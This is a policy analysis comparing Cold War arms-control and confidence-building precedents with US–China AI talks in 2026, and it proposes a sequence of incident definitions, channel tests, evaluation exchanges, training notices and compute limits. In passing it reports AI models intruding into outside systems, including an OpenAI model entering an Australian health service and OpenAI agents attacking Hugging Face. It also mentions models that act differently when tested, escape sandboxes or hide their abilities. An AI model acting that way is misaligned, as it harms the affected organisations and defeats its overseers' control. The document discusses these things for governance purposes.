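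Bessent insisted that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". That is plausible for a promise to keep humans in command, which either country can honour without slowing its research, but less so for an exchange on testing, because an American official who wants to preserve his country's lead in AI has reason to share as little as possible about how the best models work. In the same interview, Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He also said that China could buy nothing more advanced from Nvidia than its second-tier H200 chip, and had ordered few of those.

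Accusations of theft add to the reluctance. On 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York session, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The method, distillation, involves training one model on a strong model's answers to many questions. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. Beijing called the accusation "groundless".

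The accusation did not stop the two governments from meeting, and George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, thought they might discuss distillation and AI weapons once they trusted each other more. But American companies that believe Chinese rivals are copying their models are unlikely to volunteer details of their tests or safeguards. The two governments face a mild form of the conflict between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe. Even warning a rival about how a model broke out of its controls may reveal what the model can do.

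### How far the process had come by December 2026

The New York session, like the one in Geneva, was a first contact. The dialogue announced afterwards was a promise of more contacts, similar to those the two countries' presidents had made in November 2023 and May 2026. The statements on nuclear weapons and, if Bessent's account is right, on military operations were political commitments. The incident channel would become an information exchange once the two sides regularly sent notices through it, but by early December neither had reported that it was working.

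The two governments reached no binding agreement on AI. The September texts were a fact sheet and a set of Chinese statements, issued separately, and neither side presented them as creating legal obligations. The governments announced the channel within a week of Bessent's proposal in New York. The US–Soviet hotline took about six months from the American offer to the signing in 1963, but by then the negotiators had also settled the technical details. The AI negotiators still had to settle such details for the channel, and their governments had held no official session on AI in the preceding 28 months.

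Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they had tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce to settle. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

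## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the six historical cases, with a separate row for each of the 1958 conferences. Months are round figures.

| Case | First proposal | First talks | First exchange | Binding text signed | Months, proposal to talks | Months, talks to text | Negotiators | Left out | What had to be verified | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
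| Nuclear test ban | April 1958 | July 1958 | None before the treaty | August 1963 | 3 | 61 | Scientists, then diplomats | Underground tests | Tests in the air, in water and in space | Ended the signatories' atmospheric tests |
| Surprise attack | July 1958 | November 1958 | None | None | 4 | – | Officials, officers and strategists | Limits on weapons | Preparations for an attack | Adjourned after five weeks |
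| Hotline | December 1962, as a separate measure | April 1963 | August 1963 | June 1963 | 4 | 2 | Diplomats | Rules on when to use it | That the line worked | Modernised several times |
| Space cooperation | January 1961 | March 1962 | Early 1964 | May 1972 | 14 | 122 (19 from the docking talks) | Scientists, engineers, then diplomats | Rockets and future programmes | That data arrived and parts fitted | Joint flight in 1975, lapse in 1982, new agreement in 1987 |
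| Incidents at sea | Spring 1968 | October 1971 | 1972, through attachés | May 1972 | 42 | 7 | Naval officers and officials | Fixed distances | Conduct that crews could see | Reviews until at least 2021 |
| Open Skies | July 1955, revived May 1989 | February 1990 | Trial flights from 1990 | March 1992 | 415 (9 from the revival) | 25 | Diplomats | Sensors not on open sale | That aircraft carried only permitted sensors | United States left in 2020, Russia in 2021 |
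| US–China military talks | No clear date | By December 1997 | Notices of major activities, agreed in 2014 | January 1998 | Unclear | Unclear | Defence officials | Rules of conduct | Attendance at meetings | Still meeting in 2025, after several suspensions |

### Long waits and short negotiations

Governments often waited longer for an answer than they spent bargaining. The talks on incidents at sea began 42 months after they were proposed and finished seven months later. China took 40 months to show interest in a defence telephone line and signed an agreement eight months later.

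Talks on the test ban, by contrast, began within three months, but the treaty took another five years, mostly because of the dispute over inspections. The length of the bargaining seems to depend on how much access each side had to give the other. Negotiators needed about two months for the 1962 space projects and for the hotline, and seven or eight for the naval rules and the US–China telephone line. None of these opened sensitive sites to the other side. The docking agreement took 19 months, Open Skies 25 and the test ban 61. Seven negotiations are too few to rule out other explanations, though, and Open Skies also involved more than 20 governments.

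The waiting times are less reliable because they depend on which proposal is counted as the start. Negotiations on the hotline began four months after the separate American offer, but about five years after the first unsuccessful proposal in 1958. For Open Skies, the wait was shorter than the negotiations if it is counted from the proposal's revival in 1989.

The bargaining stage looks similar in a larger sample. *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (Nelson 2013) examined 43 negotiations involving the United States between 1945 and 2010. About three quarters ended within four years, with or without an agreement. Nelson counts from the start of negotiations, so the figures leave out the 42 months before the naval talks.

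Nelson also advises governments to consider scaling back their efforts after four years, because the chance of success declines. But about half of the remaining negotiations still succeeded over the next six years. Diplomats opened the test ban talks on 31 October 1958. If they had followed this advice, they would have scaled back in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis and nine months before the treaty.

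The cases also rarely move from contact to exchange to commitment in that order. For the hotline and the naval agreement, the binding text came before the exchange. Between the United States and China, the binding text came 202 months before the notices of major activities. Space is the only case where a regular exchange came well before the binding agreement, and that exchange performed poorly.

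### Recent scares

The hotline best fits the claim that rivals need a recent scare, since the two governments signed the memorandum eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The test ban treaty followed that summer. The US–China agreement of 1998 came two years after the Taiwan Strait crisis. Pedrozo argues that nearly a decade of dangerous encounters laid the groundwork for the naval agreement of 1972.

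Open Skies and the space agreement count against the claim that near-disasters lead to agreements, because neither followed one between the two sides. Some scares also led to no agreement for years. Moscow ignored the American offer of naval talks even after one of its own bombers crashed beside an American carrier. After the collision off Hainan in 2001, the United States and China took more than 14 years to adopt rules for encounters between aircraft. Frightening incidents were also so common in the Cold War that almost any agreement would have followed one within a few years.

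Two failures in Nelson's study suggest that a scare can push adversaries towards an agreement but does not guarantee one. In the Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions talks, NATO and the Warsaw Pact discussed troop cuts in Europe for 16 years without reaching an agreement. Nelson partly blames the lack of any perceived threat. At Reykjavik in 1986, by contrast, fear of nuclear catastrophe led Reagan and Gorbachev to discuss abolishing nuclear weapons. They still left without an agreement, because Reagan would not give up his missile defence plan.

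A scare is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient. It probably helps most with measures against accidents and misunderstandings, because it shows leaders what those measures are meant to prevent.

### Specialists and diplomats

Scientists agreed on a system for detecting nuclear tests in seven weeks, and Dryden and Blagonravov settled three space projects in ten weeks. The naval delegations covered most of the American agenda in one round. But diplomats also finished the hotline memorandum, including its technical annex, in ten weeks. And specialists at the surprise attack conference never agreed on an agenda, while American and Chinese officers consulted for more than 16 years before their ministries adopted rules.

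Specialists sometimes worked quickly because they left the hardest questions to others. The scientists of 1958 left open who could order an inspection, and diplomats argued about it for years. Governments also tend to give specialists narrower subjects, so simply comparing the two groups' speed is unfair to diplomats.

The naval talks are the best evidence for using specialists. Unlike the space scientists of 1962, the naval officers belonged to the organisations that had to carry out their agreement, and it worked much better than the scientists' agreement.

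### Leaving out what cannot be verified

This claim has the most support of the five. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, the hotline needed no inspectors, and ships' crews could see violations of the naval rules for themselves. Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War arms agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor alone. They argue that better satellites explain why the SALT I talks succeeded when similar talks on an arms freeze had failed in 1964. The comparison is useful, but relations between the two governments had also improved by 1972, which may explain part of the difference.

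Leaving out the difficult part did not guarantee an agreement. The Soviet Union, for example, at first rejected the partial test ban. Negotiators can also remove so much that neither side has a reason to sign. In the troop talks, the proposals shrank to token cuts, with no exchange of information to make them worthwhile.

Verification was not always necessary. The bans on nuclear weapons in orbit and on tests in outer space were both hard to verify, but governments probably accepted them because they had little wish to break them. Where the temptation to cheat was greater, as with intermediate-range missiles, they needed a form of inspection that both sides could tolerate.

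### Summit deadlines

Negotiators hurried to finish the naval and space agreements in time for the Moscow summit of May 1972. FAS dates the second round of naval talks to 17 May, eight days before the signing. NASA's deputy administrator approved the wording of the space agreement on the morning of the ceremony. In 2014 American officials also felt pressure to conclude the memoranda with China because a summit was approaching.

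The hotline negotiators worked faster without a summit, and deadlines have failed elsewhere. In May 1990 foreign ministers set aside two days to sign an Open Skies treaty, but no treaty was ready. Reagan and Gorbachev went to Reykjavik without an agreed agenda and could not settle their differences in two days.

Leaders may also schedule a summit because they expect to have something to sign. The naval officers had settled much of their text seven months before the 1972 summit, and the engineers had settled the terms of the joint flight that April. The summit deadline probably saved weeks on both agreements. Such a deadline would be less likely to settle a dispute like the one over test inspections, which divided the two sides for years.

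### Reviews and renewals

The US–Soviet naval reviews, which survived the invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of a Korean airliner, are the best evidence that regular meetings keep an agreement in effect. The US–China consultations support this less clearly. They have continued for more than 25 years, but Beijing has at times suspended them to show displeasure. The test ban treaty and the hotline have lasted without annual reviews.

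Regular meetings helped when they dealt with problems, but if an agreement needed fresh consent, they could also let a government stop it from working. The navies met to discuss complaints, and their rules stayed in force if a meeting was late. But Georgia stopped all Open Skies flights in 2018 by blocking the annual division of quotas, and the United States ended the space agreement in 1982 by not renewing it.

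The two governments also need a common interest in what the meetings are meant to protect. Pedrozo argues that Washington and Moscow both wanted free navigation, while Washington and Beijing interpret the law of the sea in opposite ways. A review can't settle that kind of dispute. A similar dispute led to the Black Sea collisions of 1988, although Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* says the naval agreement provided a basis for the later compromise.

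Ling (2012), in *Confidence-building measures*, gives a related explanation for agreements to give notice of military activity. In Ling's model, these agreements depend on how much a government could gain by exploiting the information, compared with the harm an accident could cause. A government that thinks its rival should not be in the area may not value safer encounters enough to keep such an agreement working.

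Statistical evidence on durability is limited. Nelson scored 35 agreements from 0 to 7 on their breadth and on provisions such as verification, data exchange and review conferences, and found that withdrawals were less likely among agreements with higher scores. But students coded each negotiation only once, and 24 of the agreements were still in force, so there were few endings to study. The United States and Russia have since left Open Skies, an agreement devoted entirely to transparency. Nelson also attributed the durability of the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe to its inspections and data exchanges. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, written later, describes how that treaty broke down after a revised version failed to enter into force.

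The same study compares 22 European agreements since the First World War to identify which combinations of conditions went with success or failure. Agreements between great-power rivals were more likely to fail if they capped national forces or left implementation entirely to their members. But the study did not confirm that giving implementation to an outside body leads to success. It also excludes confidence-building measures, so it provides little evidence about the hotline or the naval rules.

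### What successful cases hide

Suppose rivals made 200 first contacts, 180 on technical subjects and 20 on political ones, and one in ten of each kind led to a binding agreement. Someone who studied only the 20 successes would find that 18 began with technical talks, and might recommend starting that way, even though political contacts succeeded at the same rate.

*Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait* identifies the factors behind the success of the US–Soviet naval agreement and uses them to design an agreement for China and Taiwan. But the same factors might be just as common in agreements that achieved little. For example, the US–China agreement of 1998 also provided for annual meetings led by senior officers, yet it had produced no rules of conduct 16 years later.

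Large datasets reduce this problem but do not remove it. Nelson included failures, but 35 of the 43 negotiations (81 percent) produced an agreement. That rate is probably too high, because the sample leaves out joint statements and guidelines for future negotiations, which are common results of a first contact. It also leaves out offers that the other side refused, so it includes the successful Open Skies negotiation of 1992 but not the failed proposal of 1955.

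*Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures*, by Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues, has a much wider scope, covering 303 treaties and organisations among 125 pairs of rival states from 1945 to 2006. It also defines confidence-building more broadly, to include arms limits and even joint defence. It scores measures from one, for a single exchange of information, to five, for shared control of defence or foreign policy, and gives the 1972 naval agreement a three. Bernauer and colleagues based the scores on the effect they expected from the text, not on whether conflict declined. The dataset contains only measures that governments formally adopted, so it can't show how often rivals' talks ended without agreement. It also mostly omits the dates on which states left the measures.

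### Trust, better relations or danger

Several cases do not fit the idea that early contact builds the trust that agreements require. On that view, long contact should usually lead to agreement, and agreements without much contact should be rare. But the troop talks lasted 16 years and failed. The first space exchange led to nothing larger for most of the 1960s, and the surprise attack conference led to no second meeting. The hotline memorandum, however, took only ten weeks of direct talks, and the scientists' cooperation contributed little to the Outer Space Treaty. The governments behind both agreements had met before, since their diplomats already sat together in Geneva or at the United Nations, but there is no sign that a long record of kept promises made either agreement possible.

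Better relations between the governments explain the timing of many agreements more easily than lessons from earlier contacts do. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the space, naval and first strategic arms agreements on three consecutive days in May 1972. Edelman (2021), in *Arms Control*, writes that many arms control advocates see the years from 1988 to 1998 as a golden era, with treaties on nuclear, conventional and chemical weapons. In the same period, Washington and Moscow made parallel cuts in their deployed short-range nuclear weapons without negotiating a treaty. This suggests that both had become more willing to disarm, regardless of what they had learned from earlier contacts.

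Better relations are also only a partial explanation, because the two countries confirmed their first space exchange in the month of the Cuban missile crisis and upgraded the hotline in 1984, when relations were poor. According to a review of Winkler's book published on the Nepalese news site Khabarhub, navies can cooperate because of political tension as well as despite it. The more likely a collision is to start a war, the more both sides gain from preventing collisions. Danger can therefore lead to both contact and agreement even when neither government trusts the other.

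Researchers on international organisations face the same difficulty. In *Managing Rivalries*, Dembinski, Hasenclever and colleagues (2009) call it the "endogeneity trap". Governments design institutions to suit interests they already have, so it is hard to show that the institution caused what followed. Early studies found no link between shared membership and fewer armed disputes, though some later ones found an effect for certain kinds of organisation. Comparing pairs of rivals, Dembinski and colleagues found that institutions made relations more stable when they linked democracies through dense networks of officials and private groups. Neither the US–Soviet nor the US–China rivalry meets that condition.

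A better test would need similar cases to compare, as a dispute about International Monetary Fund (IMF) rules shows. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether states comply because they accepted an obligation or because of the conditions that led them to accept it. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The constraining power of international treaties*, replied that both can be true. They used matching, which compares similar states with and without the commitment, and still found a substantial treaty effect. The IMF has enough members for such a comparison, but there is no pair of states similar to the Cold War superpowers that never held talks.

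Cooperation during a contact is weak evidence of trust. *Detecting reciprocity at a global scale* finds that pairs of countries that reciprocate each other's actions cooperate more steadily, punish lapses more often and forgive single lapses sooner. But according to *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (2024), strict reciprocity can make a hostile state cooperate for a while, so its friendly gestures reveal less about its intentions. Officials may also simply repeat what they did before. Goldstein and Freeman (1991), in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, describe a long-running disagreement over whether great powers respond to each other or follow bureaucratic routine. Annual meetings could continue for years because of either reciprocity or routine.

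The effects of early contact are easier to trace in the details of later agreements. NASA's demand for specific goals in 1971 and the 1973 protocol protecting merchant ships both came from experience with earlier arrangements. Nelson finds that the SALT negotiators used preliminary rounds to gather information, which helped them reach an agreement. The test-detection conference is the clearest case of a contact leading to the next stage, but the treaty still took another five years.

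## In what order and how fast AI commitments could follow

Since September 2026 the United States and China have promised to talk regularly about AI and to open a channel for incident warnings, but they have published no plan for what comes next. Researchers and former officials have proposed several. Most of these plans would begin with warnings, definitions or testing methods and leave limits on AI until later, if they include limits at all. A few people argue that there is no time for this step-by-step approach, because AI may soon improve faster than rivals have usually negotiated.

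### From drones to general-purpose models

Early proposals focused on military machines. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" that drew on the 1972 naval agreement. Drones and uncrewed ships would follow agreed rules when they met another country's forces. A navy can see what a drone does without reading its code, so violations would often be visible.

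Horowitz and Scharre preferred rules that neither side would gain by breaking. For example, a country might announce that its uncrewed ships never fire first but always fire back, which would give others a reason not to shoot at them. They cited the existing law on attacking merchant ships as an example of rules that failed in the First World War. Submarines had to surface to follow it, which exposed them to attack, so they sank ships without restriction.

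By 2023 attention had turned to general-purpose models. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held for companies, officials and academics. The participants suggested crisis hotlines, sharing information about incidents, publishing descriptions of what models can do, and joint red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They liked these measures partly because governments could start small and add detail as the technology changed. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed a hotline between the two countries about three weeks after their officials met in Geneva.

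### What the proposals of 2026 would do first

Godek and Elmgren model their proposal in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* on the 1998 US–China maritime agreement. Officials would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for warnings and review incidents afterwards. Companies and technical agencies would join the working groups. The maritime agreement is a good model for lasting talks but a worse one for producing rules, which took more than 16 years.

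*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) proposes starting with how to test models for extreme risks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also proposes that experts compare testing methods, but insists that this should not be a negotiation in which one side adopts a safeguard in return for something from the other. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that before the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, both governments already wanted human control and negotiated only when and how to say so. They would leave red lines until the exchanges had built some trust. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they criticise, wants agreements that constrain Chinese AI development and, to a lesser extent, American capabilities.

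Speakers at the Brookings Institution in October were similarly cautious, according to *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. Kyle Chan of Brookings recommended "selective sharing", starting with limited and even public information about incidents. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thought technical exchanges could improve safety without binding either side. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary data.

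Some former officials value talks even if they produce no agreement. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in Beijing, as saying that talks show Washington where China is going with AI and where it has succeeded or failed. But Chu also mentioned learning about China's vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them, which gives Beijing a good reason to send diplomats who know little. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, makes a less one-sided case. He argues that nothing can replace direct dialogue between the governments, "even if it is quite modest at first".

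In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked thirteen people to rate the chance of progress on twelve possible topics. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six were experts from track 2 talks or AI safety. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample is tiny and came mostly from Kimmel's own contacts, but it suggests that people who have negotiated with Beijing expect less from it. It also suggests that a serious topic such as nuclear risk can be among the easiest to make progress on.

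### A candidate sequence

The table combines steps from these proposals into one possible order. At each step, the two governments would have to reveal more than at the one before. No government has adopted this order.

| Step | What each side would do | What its rival would learn | An easy way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define a reportable incident | Agree on a written list of events | Which dangers it takes seriously | Insist on wording that leaves out its own likely failures |
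| 2. Test the channel | Answer practice warnings, some of them unannounced | Who answers, and how fast | Answer the tests but ignore real warnings, or call an attack an accident |
| 3. Exchange evaluation methods | Explain how it tests models for extreme risks | What it can and cannot detect | Share old methods and keep the best ones |
| 4. Notify training runs or deployments | Announce the largest ones in advance | The size and timing of its leading projects | Split a run into parts or rent computers abroad |
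| 5. Accept a verified limit | Stay within the limit and let the other side check | Where its chips are and how it uses them | Hide a data centre, or get more from the same computing power |

### Defining incidents and testing the channel

Shoker and colleagues could not settle what counts as an incident, but they separated dangerous new abilities, such as designing a biochemical agent, from large-scale misuse, such as a disinformation campaign. Before the September talks, Chinese state television proposed distinguishing "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends turning this distinction into a shared definition that starts narrow and expands later.

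The definition should list visible effects, such as a model entering another organisation's network without permission, because that would be easier to apply than a test of motives. Kimmel recalls that in 2015 the two countries promised not to steal trade secrets online "with the intent of" helping their own companies, and neither trusted the other to judge intent. Each government could classify some well-known incidents on its own, including the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, and then compare its answers with the other's. The Center for American Progress proposes that American experts brief the Chinese side on that attack.

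The wording matters in both languages, as the confusion over seismographs after 1958 shows. But a rough definition is enough to open a channel. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963 without listing the occasions for using it, and agreed on some of these only in 1971.

A practice message can show that the equipment works and that somebody is on duty, but it cannot show whether leaders will let that person answer in a crisis. In February 2023, for example, China refused an American call. Shoker and colleagues suggest tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imaginary emergency. If one team needed ten hours to get permission to reply, both governments would find out before a real incident. But officials may be freer to answer in an exercise than when their country is accused of an attack.

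### Comparing tests

Singer thinks the two sides can explain how they organise red teams without revealing the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or the specialist biology knowledge they put into a model. Sheehan suggests discussing how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build closed environments that models cannot escape. There may already be some common ground, as Shanghai AI Lab has tested models for extreme risks and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results were similar to his company's.

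A government could still listen carefully and offer little in return. Any test results it reported would also be hard to confirm. Shoker and colleagues note that published results often describe a version of a model that outsiders cannot use, so nobody else can repeat the tests.

One remedy would be for both governments to test the same model. Chinese companies release most of their models openly, so American and Chinese laboratories could both examine the same one and compare results. Open Skies crews found a mismatch in a similar way, by photographing painted targets. A shared test would show how well the methods agree, but not how either country's secret models behave.

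In the 1962 space exchange, satellite data were of little use to scientists who did not know how the instruments worked. AI test scores would likewise be of little use without an explanation of how the tests worked. Both sides would also have to contribute. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours sharing evaluation methods but says China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US", according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

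### Announcing training runs

A notice could cover any training run that used more than an agreed amount of computation. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy commentary *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* lists a computing threshold, testing before deployment and incident reporting among the measures that countries could apply together.

This step has some precedent. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of nuclear sites for decades, and in 2014 the United States and China agreed to notify each other of major military activities. But notice of a training run would be more sensitive than a list of locations, because it would tell a rival when a valuable model was about to exist. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, already expect that China could probably steal the method for training such a model, and perhaps the finished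 model too. By Ling's reasoning, a government would refuse to give notice if it feared theft more than an accident.

Notices of deployment would be less sensitive, since the public learns about a release anyway. But they would not cover dangers that arise before release. The OpenAI model that entered an Australian health statistics service in June 2026 did so during internal training and evaluation.

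### A limit that both sides can check

The partial test ban suggests limiting only what the two sides can observe. For AI that probably means hardware, because data centres and chips are harder to hide than software. But Shoker and colleagues warn that hardware controls are unlikely to be enough to prevent misuse, since developers keep finding ways to get more from the same machines and anyone can adapt an open model.

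Suppose two governments agree to a ceiling of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for a training run, and each year developers need only a third of the computation they needed the year before to get the same result. (These figures are invented.) After two years, a model that once needed 9 × 10²⁷ operations would fit under the ceiling. The governments would have to lower the ceiling every year to keep it equally strict, and either could block the new figure, as Georgia blocked the Open Skies quotas in 2018.

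A rival's good record on the earlier steps would not show that it would keep such a limit, because those steps offer too little reward for cheating. A short trial could reduce the large jump in stakes from notices to limits. The two governments might hold their largest training runs below a ceiling for three months, inspect a few data centres and then let the arrangement lapse. Fearon's model also implies that they would bargain less hard over terms that were due to expire soon.

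### Where the naval comparison weakens

In 1972, navies commanded their own ships, but most AI developers are companies, and officials cannot report what a company has not told them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single US institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models, deciding on their release or negotiating with a rival about their risks. China has a similar problem, though its structure is different.

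Singer recommends that the American government work closely with developers while allowing for their commercial interests. Kimmel suggests that the government first ask companies and researchers for public comments, as it did for its trade talks with China. Shoker and colleagues point out that other industries share safety information by removing names or going through a trusted third party. These methods could help with routine reports, but a warning about an attack in progress must name the system and the target to be useful.

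AI safety methods may also make a rival stronger, unlike rules that keep its warships clear of American carriers. CNAS cautioned that better testing would help an adversary field more effective AI weapons, so a government would have to decide whether it feared reliable enemy systems more than unreliable ones.

Shoker and colleagues reply that safety research and performance research are separate enough for countries to share one and withhold the other. The Center for American Progress goes further and wants both governments to publish their work on alignment and control, which covers methods for keeping models in line with their developers' intentions and under human authority. It thinks the United States could benefit from publishing even if China did not, because Chinese companies might use the methods to make their own models safer. Whether safety can be separated from performance probably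 depends on the method. A technique for spotting a model that hides its abilities mainly helps the model's overseers, but one that makes agents follow long instructions reliably would also be useful to an army.

Software is also harder to monitor than ships. Vaynman and Volpe describe a general dilemma in which states want to restrict a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. The dilemma is acute for AI because the same model can write business software and look for weaknesses in a power grid. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, a sceptical commentary from an American think tank, adds that AI has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage. A model's parameter count is a poor measure of what it can do, and a research programme that obeyed a treaty would look the same as one that broke it.

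The naval agreement is therefore a better precedent for drones at sea than for limits on AI training. Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, cited it in 2020 when he proposed confidence-building measures that would include military AI. The original American proposal also used the comparison in this narrower way.

### Slow steps and fast technology

In their update of 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, started from an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. All the forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They use the term for the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than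 employ the world's best human ones without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The naval agreement took just over four years from proposal to signature. At that rate, an agreement on the warning system Bessent proposed in September 2026 would be signed in late 2030. The hotline took six months from the separate American offer. If each of the five steps also took six months, one after another from September 2026, the last would be completed in March 2029. To finish by the end of 2027, the two governments would need to complete a step every three months.

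The forecast may be wrong, and the group's views have changed quickly. Less than three months earlier, the member who expected the fastest progress put the chance of such a system before 2029 at only 50%. But if a government waits until the forecast is proved right, it will have no time left to negotiate.

Lifland and colleagues conclude that developers should pause their work or slow it substantially, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. In July the AI Futures Project had published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kimmel describes as proposing declarations of computing power and a pause in training by 2029. The Center for American Progress does not expect a treaty soon, but it wanted American officials to ask at the first session whether China would consider slowing AI development. It argues that researchers working on how to control AI lack time more than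 money or chips, and that the two sides need only understand the danger, not trust each other.

The 1958 halt in nuclear testing, which lasted almost three years without agreed verification, offers some support for starting with a large commitment. A big early step may also reveal more about a rival than a series of low-stakes ones.

But the nuclear powers could detect many of each other's tests from outside the other's territory, and the Soviet Union ended the testing halt openly. During an AI pause, a company could continue training in a building that looks like any other data centre. The R Street Institute cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as a warning, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built up a huge weapons programme while other countries kept their promise. On 8 September, Bessent rejected a pause for a simpler reason: "We can't pause. You can't, because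 the Chinese won't pause."

An unverified pause might still hold if both governments became more afraid of losing control of their own AI than of falling behind. Neither Washington nor Beijing has shown that it feels this way, and both are spending heavily to develop advanced AI.

The two governments could also save time without skipping steps. Most of the naval agreement's four years passed before talks began. Under the candidate sequence, the governments could start comparing tests before they finish defining incidents. Engineers could try out ways of checking data centres before any limit exists, as Open Skies crews flew practice missions for years before their treaty entered into force. Negotiators could draft a limit, subject to their governments' approval, and keep it ready, much as the idea of a hotline already existed before the Cuban missile crisis.

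### Who gains from talking

The R Street Institute supports talks but does not want the United States to sign any agreement, because others could use limits on American companies to catch up. Its example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped battleship tonnage. Japan withdrew in 1934 and built freely, while the other navies had planned for years around the limits. Kimmel reports that American hawks also complain that long negotiations suit Beijing because they delay any change to the status quo. Senator Richard Blumenthal feared that talks would probably lead to the theft of intellectual property, according to Semafor.

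Kimmel writes that Beijing may see proposals for a deal as a covert way to contain China's rise. China seems to be racing for nuclear parity with the United States instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and Kimmel thinks it may take the same approach to AI.

Which side is right depends on the kind of limit. Suppose American AI scores 100 on some measure, Chinese AI scores 90, and each gains 10 points a year. If both stop at once, the United States keeps its 10-point lead. If both accept a ceiling of 110, the United States reaches it after one year and China after two, and the lead disappears. The country that is ahead should therefore prefer a halt, and the country behind should prefer a ceiling, so they could agree that AI needs limits and still insist on different ones.

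The two sides disagree less about the steps before a limit than about the limit itself. A warning about an escaped agent protects whichever country receives it, and the stronger side has reason to want its rival's models to be safe. Exchanging evaluation methods is a less equal trade, because the country with better methods gives away more. Kimmel answers the hawks by proposing to leave export controls in the existing economic talks and concentrate on dangers to both countries, such as terrorists using AI to make chemical or biological weapons.

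The gap between the two may also be shrinking. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. Benchmarks may understate the difference, especially since American companies have stronger models that they have not released. The United States would lose less by giving up a smaller lead, but both countries would also have more reason to think they could win.
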